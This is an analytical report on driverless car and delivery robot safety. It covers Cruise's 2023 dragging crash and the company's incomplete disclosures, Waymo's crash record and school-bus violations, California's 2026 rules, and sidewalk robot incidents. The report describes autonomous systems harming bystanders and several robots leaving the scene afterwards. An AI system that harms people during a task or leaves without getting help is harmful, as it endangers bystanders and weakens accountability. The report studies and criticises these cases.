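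Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of traffic. Stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of this may have influenced the design. A car that stays in a live lane can also cause a second crash. But after a car has hit something it cannot identify, waiting usually delays other drivers only briefly, while moving may kill a person trapped underneath.

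Koopman recommends that a driverless car wait briefly for remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the car while it still drives itself. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging. Remote staff also make mistakes, as Waymo's have around schoolchildren, so a car should stay still until somebody has positively confirmed that nobody is underneath.

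### Staying still and getting help

Human drivers have a duty to stop after injuring someone. Exponent conceded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A driverless car's equivalent duty is to detect that a person may be hurt or trapped, stay where it is and get help. Staying at the scene is also at issue in Tallinn, where it is disputed whether a delivery robot left after an incident.

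A passer-by called the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Emergency crews arrived about six minutes later and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still. Cruise still classed the crash as minor after twenty minutes and did not raise it to the most serious level until 11:31 p.m., two hours after it happened.

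It is uncertain what the remote staff knew. One told a Cruise interviewer that they saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that they seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw. Even if they did not know about the dragging, they had seen the car hit a pedestrian, which was reason enough to call an ambulance.

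Cruise also had a duty to pedestrians its cars might hit in the future. On 3 October its engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they could make the cars better at detecting people close to or beneath them. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". That record did not resolve the engineers' concern, because every other car with the same software could misread a similar impact.

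### What Cruise disclosed

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise director told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, had learned of the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. The table shows what Cruise then told the press, local officials, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The DMV issued Cruise's driverless permits, and NHTSA is the federal regulator.

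| Audience | Date in 2023 | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 3 October | A video ending at the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately |
| Mayor's office | 3 October | The full video over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA, meeting | 3 October | The full video, which kept cutting out, with no mention of the dragging; Cruise sent the file that afternoon |
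| DMV, meeting | 3 October | The full video by Cruise's account, only part of it by the DMV's; no mention of the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire departments | 3 October | The full video and a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA, written reports | 3 and 10 October | Accounts that left out the dragging |
| DMV, further meetings | 13 to 16 October | The full video |
| NHTSA, written report | 2 November | An account that included the dragging |

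Cruise planned to play the video and wait for questions. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue", but nobody from Cruise raised it at the meeting. Someone there remarked that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about who said this first, and it was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had already moved with a pedestrian underneath.

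Cruise had some excuse, because early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and executives were preoccupied with correcting them. NHTSA also had the full video within hours and could have asked about it. But the agency's rules required a written description of events before, during and after the crash, and Cruise had left the drafting largely to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging. Cruise's second report listed no updates, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed it.

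Bystanders especially need the operator to be candid because it holds most of the evidence. A woman trapped under a car has no access to its sensor logs, and a regulator may not know what to ask for. If the operator leaves out the worst part of what happened, other pedestrians remain exposed to a fault that nobody outside the company knows about.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm worked for both Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that Quinn Emanuel's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

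### The price of the crash and the omissions

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In early November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a collision. Vogt resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees.

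Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- In June the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, approved a settlement of $112,500. Fortune (2024) had reported a possible fine of $1.5 million and an offer from Cruise of $75,000.
- On 30 September Cruise entered a consent order with NHTSA, which imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete crash reports and required a corrective action plan.
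- In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge and drop it if the company keeps to the terms.

The press reported in May 2024 that Cruise had settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the crash was not the only reason.

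The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with GM's spending. Losing the permits did far more damage because it stopped the business in its home city. Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its operations mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, more than because of the crash itself. That is plausible, although the DMV also had a safety reason for the suspension.

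### California's rules in late 2026

California has since passed a law on driverless cars, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted detailed regulations, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency-response provisions have been in force since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

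Companies that run cars without a human on board must now staff a telephone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice link with the same response time. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. When officials declare an area off limits in an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

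These duties would have solved only part of the problem in 2023, when emergency crews did reach Cruise's remote staff. The car moved before anyone had checked, and Cruise called nobody. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains no express duty to phone the emergency services or to keep a car still until someone has ruled out a trapped person. It requires companies to explain how a car will stop after a system failure, including by moving clear of traffic where practicable. However, the DMV can refuse or suspend a permit over an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", a phrase that closely fits the dragging.

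The reporting rules have closed a clearer gap. In 2023 Cruise concluded that the state's collision form with a narrative section applied only to cars on testing permits, so it sent the DMV a form containing only insurance information. Companies with deployment permits must now give the DMV the full crash reports they file with NHTSA, by the same deadlines, even if NHTSA withdraws its reporting order. The required data recorder only has to cover the 30 seconds before a collision, which would have missed the dragging, but the DMV can demand further video and data. The DMV can also shorten the deadline after a serious injury and suspend a permit over misleading answers.

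Since 1 July, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because of danger to others. The notice provisions set no fine, and under AB 1777 a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. A notice mainly gives the DMV a record of the violation and a reason to ask for more information.

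The DMV can now restrict where and when a company's cars run, and how many, without suspending the whole permit. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of Waymo's cars had entered an active construction closure and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said the construction-site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV therefore did not wait for an injury, but its order still allowed Waymo's cars on city streets.

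## Waymo's robotaxis around schoolchildren

Waymo has published far more evidence of its cars' safety than any other robotaxi operator. It voluntarily reports how many miles they drive without a human driver. Other operators release little or nothing, so researchers cannot work out how often their cars crash per mile. According to the published figures, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Yet in January 2026 one of them hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and others have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Children usually know less about the cars than other bystanders do and are less able to avoid them.

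### The record over 271 million miles

In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission proposed licensing automated vehicles only if they show a positive balance of risks, meaning that they cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace. To measure this, researchers need crash rates for automated cars and for human drivers in similar conditions, and enough miles to tell whether the rates differ.

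Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta metropolitan areas. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

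| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people both inside and outside the car. For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also scales up the human injury figure because police never hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

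The benchmark cannot adjust for the time of day, and it compares fairly new cars with a human-driven fleet that includes many old ones. Waymo cites a separate analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses the age difference. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

The best independent check on Waymo's findings comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The method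 is subjective, but it differs enough from Waymo's that the agreement on injuries is persuasive.

The IIHS study provides much less evidence about bystanders. It found only one reportable Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists in about 50 million miles. The pedestrian figure is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from 97 per cent lower than that of human drivers to 69 per cent higher. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for pedestrians therefore comes mainly from the company's own, larger analysis, although Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can check the results.

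Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that the company's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers Waymo's overall injury rate. This does not affect the pedestrian figures, so the 93 per cent reduction is a better guide for bystanders than the 82 per cent one.

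Empty miles still expose pedestrians to extra traffic. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. That seems unlikely for trips that replace a taxi or a private car. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk adds risk to other people from the first mile.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles on comparable roads. At that rate, they would be in about six over the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo's cars had been in two, the difference could still be due to chance. Only about three Waymo crashes caused serious injury or death, so there cannot have been many deaths. But nobody can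 yet reliably estimate the percentage reduction in fatal crashes.

The crash figures also do not separate children from adults, and they leave out dangerous driving that doesn't hit anyone, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody aboard. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and hurried through the gap into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

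This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl came from the robotaxi's left, so she had nearly cleared its front when it hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

Waymo responded much better than Cruise had in 2023. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services. The agent later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

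Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That helps explain the collision, but a child darting between cars is one of the most predictable hazards outside a school. A robotaxi's designer has to allow for it, just as Uber should have allowed for jaywalkers.

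Waymo said after the crash that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. The company's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison is demanding in one respect, because the modeled driver is sober and watching the hazard, and many real drivers are not. The claim is also plausible, because braking hard about 0.3 seconds sooner would account for the difference in speed, and software can easily react that much faster than a person.

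In the claim, a driver "in the same situation" is presumably already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears. But a careful driver who had noticed the school, the time of day and the line of cars might have been going more slowly by then.

NHTSA (2026), the federal regulator, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" at this earlier stage, given how close it was to the school during drop-off hours and that young pedestrians were present. It noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. Outside a school at that hour, either would be a warning that children might be getting out of cars, though double-parked cars would be a stronger one.

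The car was well below the 25 mph speed limit at the point of impact, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance the car would cover in about two seconds. NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo's software keeps to posted limits around schools. Even if the car complied, a speed limit is the highest lawful speed in good conditions, and that speed may not be safe beside a line of cars with children in them.

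### Why slowing beforehand matters

A simple calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes take effect plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. The table assumes a dry road, hard braking at a steady 7 metres per second squared, and a child who steps out 6 metres ahead and stays in the car's path. It compares delays of half a second and one second.

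| Speed | Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Outcome at 6 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | 3.8 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m | Hits the child at about 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 1.0 s | 7.6 m | 4.1 m | 11.7 m | Hits the child at 17 mph |
| 10 mph | 0.5 s | 2.2 m | 1.4 m | 3.7 m | Stops 2.3 m short |
| 10 mph | 1.0 s | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 5.9 m | Stops just short |

The distances are rounded separately. They are not a reconstruction of the Santa Monica crash, because the NTSB's preliminary account does not give the distance at which the girl became visible.

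In this example, a car travelling at 17 mph would need 4.1 metres to stop even if it braked the instant the child appeared, more than the 3.7 metres it would need from 10 mph after a half-second delay. Quicker software therefore cannot fully make up for the higher approach speed. Speed also matters if there is a collision, because a car has almost three times as much kinetic energy at 17 mph as at 10 mph.

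Slowing down has little downside when a robotaxi does it only for a good reason. Driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes about nine seconds longer. Slowing to 10 mph beside every parked car would hold up traffic and might provoke rear-end collisions or risky overtaking. But the cues to slow down in Santa Monica were unusually strong, and the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school.

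Waymo could be right that its car braked better than an attentive person would have, and NHTSA could still find that the car had approached too fast. Britain plans to judge automated vehicles against a "careful and competent" human driver, who would probably have slowed down for the queue. Many ordinary drivers would not have, which is one reason a benchmark based on the average driver can be too lenient near a school.

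### The school bus in Austin

The girl in Santa Monica was hidden until the last moment, but the hazard in Austin, Texas, was in plain view. A Waymo car correctly stopped for it, then drove on after a human gave it the wrong answer.

American school buses flash red lights and extend stop arms while children get on and off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, in both directions on an undivided road. Children learn to expect traffic to stop, so this is one of the few cases in which bystanders have some training. But the training can put them in more danger if a driver ignores the signals, because a child who trusts the stop arm may step out without checking.

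At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, as did a vehicle behind the Waymo car. Nobody was hit, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

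Remote assistance exists for situations like this one. Waymo says the service is part of why it has been able to expand safely, and it cites an independent audit that found its programme in line with industry best practice. But good procedures do not prevent every wrong answer, so the system also has to limit the harm a wrong answer can do.

As after the Cruise crash, waiting would have done little harm. A wrong "Yes" would probably have held the car for a minute or less, whereas the wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. A safer design would make it harder for an agent to release the car than to hold it. For example, the car could stay still until its own sensors detected that the stop arms had folded, or until a second agent confirmed the "No". The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent made the mistake. The agent may have inferred from the other vehicles passing the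 bus that its signals were off, but that is speculation.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the Waymo car did no worse than most of the traffic around it. Waymo's cars may even pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do. To find out, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group encounters and how many it passes, but the published crash data include neither number.

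Comparing rates would still not show how many cars a single fault can affect. When a human driver passes a bus, the mistake is usually that driver's own, but a fault in Waymo's software can recur in every car that runs it, and a badly designed remote assistance procedure can cause errors across the whole fleet. One good correction can also fix every car at once, which fining individual drivers cannot do.

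### The recall and what followed

Waymo had already tried to make such a correction. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after reports of its cars passing school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

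On 10 December 2025 Waymo notified NHTSA of recall 25E-084, a software update for 3,067 cars. The defect could cause a car to pass a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. Waymo said it had installed the new software in every affected car by 17 November. The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

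The incident on East Oltorf Street happened eight weeks after Waymo said the work was complete. Two days later, Austin's school district reported another incident, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. The update may have partly worked on 12 January, because the car stopped and requested help. If so, the remaining weakness was the human's response to that request, which a change to the driving software alone would not have fixed.

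On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo cars, to assess whether the company's remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Claims Journal reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after the November 2025 update. The agency has not yet concluded that the remedy failed, but the timing is a serious reason to doubt that it worked.

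Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This may mean that later changes worked, and it is consistent with most post-update incidents having happened during the winter. But a car can pass a bus without anybody recording it or issuing a citation, and schools were closed for part of the period. The share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars passed in each month of term would be a better test.

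The NTSB's accounts of both January cases are preliminary. It has not determined a probable cause for either, and its later findings could change the details, particularly the remote agent's answer and the speed in Santa Monica.

### Why a good average may not be enough

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, and the legal scholar William Widen argue that regulators should require automated vehicles to cause less total harm than human drivers, but should not treat that as sufficient. In one of their hypothetical examples, which closely resembles the Austin problem, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman and Widen think society might well reject such cars despite the lives saved.

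One of Koopman and Widen's two main reasons is negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Courts decide whether a driver was negligent on the facts of each case, and a good record does not excuse a careless act. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold a computer driver to the standard it already applies to human drivers, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

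The school-bus incidents fit this argument well. In the United States, breaking a traffic law without an excuse can establish negligence by itself. If the car on East Oltorf Street had hit a child, Waymo's 271 million miles would not have made it lawful to pass the bus. The Santa Monica case is harder to judge, because nobody has yet shown that the car broke a traffic law. But Koopman and Widen expect automated cars to drive defensively and to anticipate pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. They also insist that safety statistics include crashes in which somebody else was mainly to blame, as Waymo's do.

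Koopman and Widen's other reason is risk transfer, since average risk can fall while the risk to one group rises. A new car design might, for example, protect its occupants at the expense of pedestrians. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the additional pedestrians who die gain nothing from the improvement.

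Waymo's figures show no sign that risk has shifted onto pedestrians as a whole, since injury crashes involving them have fallen by more than the average. Risk could still have shifted onto a smaller group, such as children at bus stops. The evidence of that so far consists of traffic violations rather than injuries, and there is no human rate to compare it with. It shows a recurring danger to children who have little ability to protect themselves, but not that they are worse off than before.

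Koopman and Widen's principle becomes hard to apply if regulators divide the public too finely. Automated cars make different mistakes from human drivers, so with enough small groups, at least one will almost certainly face more risk than before. Giving every such group a veto would block cars that protect nearly everyone else. A more workable rule would give priority to especially vulnerable groups and to patterns of harm that a company can prevent at reasonable cost. Koopman and Widen stress both considerations, and both apply to school buses.

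They also say that developers should follow the industry's own safety standards and that regulators should assess dangerous behaviours one at a time. They consider ethical questions too, such as whether a company is open about its crashes and whether it shifts blame onto test drivers. The American recall system already works largely behaviour by behaviour. NHTSA looked into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses without first having to decide whether they were safer than human drivers overall.

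The size of the improvement also matters. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance might require a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is five to six times lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes with pedestrians is about 13 times lower. Those figures exceed the lower threshold, at least for injuries, but are far below the higher one.

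### The cost of delay

The best reply to Koopman and Widen is that bystanders will also die if regulators keep safer cars off the road until they are nearly perfect, because human drivers will go on hitting people in the meantime. Those victims have not consented to the risk either, and they are easier to overlook because nobody can identify which of them a robotaxi would not have hit.

The RAND Corporation researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in 2017, when they compared introducing automated cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, they found that earlier introduction prevented more harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state highway safety officials, makes a similar point about public attitudes in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash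 less often*. He complains that people expect automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how delay would affect pedestrian safety. Its analysis implies 87 fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, or about one fewer for every three million miles. Waymo said in an earlier safety update that it was driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace, taking the whole fleet off the road would lead to roughly one extra pedestrian injury crash a week if human drivers covered the same miles. The number would be lower if human drivers did not replace some of the trips Waymo's cars make empty.

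Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can know early on whether a new system will reduce deaths. Developers who appeal to future benefits are therefore asking people on the road today to accept a risk for the sake of people later, with no guarantee that the benefits will arrive. This was a strong objection to Uber's testing in 2018, but it is weaker against Waymo in 2026 because Waymo has already reduced injuries. Uber had no comparable safety record. The objection still applies to operators that do not publish their mileage. IIHS president David Harkey warns in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

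The argument from delay is much stronger against a ban than against a specific correction. Waymo could make its cars wait until a bus has folded its stop arms, drive more slowly past queues outside schools, or avoid certain streets when children are arriving and leaving. These measures would delay passengers slightly and preserve nearly all of the safety benefit. Suspending the whole fleet would be harder to defend on the present evidence, because it would probably lead to more pedestrian injuries than the known school-bus violations have caused. That could change if NHTSA found that the violations were continuing and Waymo could not stop them, since a single collision at a bus stop could kill a child.

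## Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots are small wheeled vehicles that carry meals and groceries over short distances, mostly along pavements. They usually drive themselves, but remote staff can take over. Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia, is one of the largest operators. Its robots have made more than nine million deliveries in seven countries, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. Uber Eats also uses robots from Avride, which stand 33 inches (84 cm) tall, weigh about 150 pounds (68 kg) and travel at up to 5 mph (8 km/h).

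A car at 25 mph has roughly 500 times as much kinetic energy as a delivery robot at full speed, so the robot is far less likely to kill the person it hits. But it can still knock over a pedestrian, bring down a cyclist or make a bus brake hard, and each of these has happened since 2023.

### The red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a Starship robot working for the delivery company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply but still hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport, the municipal company that runs the buses, said up to nine people were injured. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, classes the injuries as minor.

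The injured passengers had no contact with the robot, and some may not have known it was there until after they fell. They could not have stepped out of its way. Most of a delivery robot's safety features protect people close to it. Sensors stop it before it touches someone, and low weight and speed soften the impact if the sensors fail. These features do not protect a person standing in a bus. The "danger zone" in European machinery law also leaves such people out. To protect people in other vehicles, the robot has to obey traffic signals even when its sensors detect nobody nearby.

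The driver might have spared the passengers by braking gently and hitting the robot, but would first have had to be sure that the low shape ahead was not a child or a dog. It is unreasonable to expect drivers to judge that in a second or two, in the dark.

Starship said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that "exceptional situations do occur" (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). The combination may have been unusual, but Tallinn is dark at 6 p.m. for about five months of the year, and cities are full of bright advertisements. When a robot's reading of a signal is uncertain, it can wait for the next one and deliver the meal late, so the designers could have required much more certainty before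 it crossed. However, the software may have been highly confident in its wrong reading, in which case extra caution would not have helped.

Starship has since routed its robots away from the junction while it investigates. This protects people at that junction but not at others with similar lighting. The problem is not limited to Starship. In May 2026 an Avride robot in Philadelphia entered a crossing against a stop signal and collided with a truck, according to Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). That collision damaged only the robot's wheel. An earlier collision between a robot and a bus in Tallinn, in April 2020, also injured nobody.

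The two companies disagree about what the robot did next. Tallinn Transport said the robot left before the police arrived, and board member Andrei Novikov said it had driven away after the collision. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that the company added that leaving without meeting the legal obligations of someone in a traffic accident may be an offence. According to The Machine Record, Starship cited telemetry, the data the robot sends back as it drives, and said the robot ended up in a safe place at the roadside and waited there for some minutes.

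Both accounts could be true, since the robot could have waited several minutes and still left before the police came. A camera on the bus recorded the impact and the robot being pushed across the road (Kaper, 2026, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*), but Starship holds the record of the robot's later movements. Moving it out of the traffic was sensible, because nobody was trapped underneath, as the woman in San Francisco had been. It matters more whether anyone at Starship realised that passengers were hurt, and whether the company contacted the bus driver or the police before the robot left.

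### The parking attendant in Arizona

Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, was at work when a Starship robot crossed in front of her. She waited for it to pass and walked behind it. The robot then reversed into her and knocked her to the ground. She had a four-inch (10 cm) cut on her left arm, complained of pain in her lower back and had trouble walking.

The injury happened on 22 September 2023, according to court records cited in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). Some confusion about the date probably comes from a 2024 article by the news site 404 Media, which placed the incident in "last September".

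That article, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize* (2024), quotes the police report at length. A police officer watched video and found that it supported Perez's account. After she fell, the robot moved forward a few feet, then reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. It waited, then left, almost driving into the path of a car entering the garage. Accounts differ on whether the robot touched her the second time.

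Starship said the robot had made contact at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle. That might explain the first reversal, but the officer saw no vehicle or other obstacle in front of the robot during the second. When 404 Media asked about this, the company declined to discuss the details.

Perez let the robot pass and crossed behind it, as most careful pedestrians would with a moving vehicle. Designers should expect this, so the robot needs to check the space behind it before reversing and give people time to react. Even a gentle impact at low speed can make an older person fall and suffer a serious injury.

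Perez is suing Starship for negligence and strict product liability. Her lawyers argue that the robot was defective and that Starship was using the campus to test and develop its technology. Arizona requires companies to have an agent who actively monitors a delivery robot and can take physical control of it. The suit therefore also names an unidentified remote worker, who allegedly either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. *Can You Believe It?* (Carey, 2026) reports that Starship blames Perez's own negligence, her earlier injuries and a third party. The police account makes the claim that Perez was negligent look weak, but how much of her present condition the fall caused is a medical question that can't be settled from the video.

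The monitoring rule resembles Uber's reliance on a safety driver in Tempe, a short distance from the campus. A remote worker can prevent a sudden reversal only if they are watching that robot when it happens and can stop it within a second or so. This is difficult even for someone watching a single screen.

Starship's response to the injury was also poor. An employee asked police for Perez's contact details to offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes" for food deliveries. 404 Media had earlier reported that campus police forces were told to contact Starship immediately after any incident so that it could "lead" the investigation. The police did not charge or cite Starship. In another case, two students took a robot to their dormitory and returned it undamaged. Starship first declined to support a prosecution, but changed its mind nine days later and gave police data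 on the robot's movements. The police arrested the students for felony theft. Starship therefore had detailed records and could choose when to supply them, which is a good reason not to let it lead an inquiry into its own robot.

### The cyclist in Jersey City

Conor Shannon was cycling home from work in Jersey City, New Jersey, at about 5 p.m. on 22 October 2025 when, he says, an Avride robot suddenly entered the bike lane on Varick Street. The collision threw him over the handlebars onto his head and neck, and left him with concussion and a broken collarbone.

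Sarah Ahern, an eyewitness, told News 12 New Jersey (*New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'*, 2026) that the robot had pulled directly into Shannon's path and then tried to turn and finish its delivery. She blocked it with her leg and took photographs before it continued. Her account is helpful because Shannon lost consciousness and remembers little of the aftermath. Avride has declined to comment on the details.

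The robot's top speed of 5 mph did little to protect Shannon, because most of the energy in such a crash comes from the cyclist. A cyclist who hits a sturdy object at 15 mph is likely to fall whether or not it is moving. A speed limit for robots mainly helps people on foot. To protect cyclists, a robot must wait at the edge of a bike lane until the lane is clear, as a driver does before turning across one. Avride says on its website that collisions with people and obstacles are "out of the question", but no company could honestly claim that about a machine in a crowded street.

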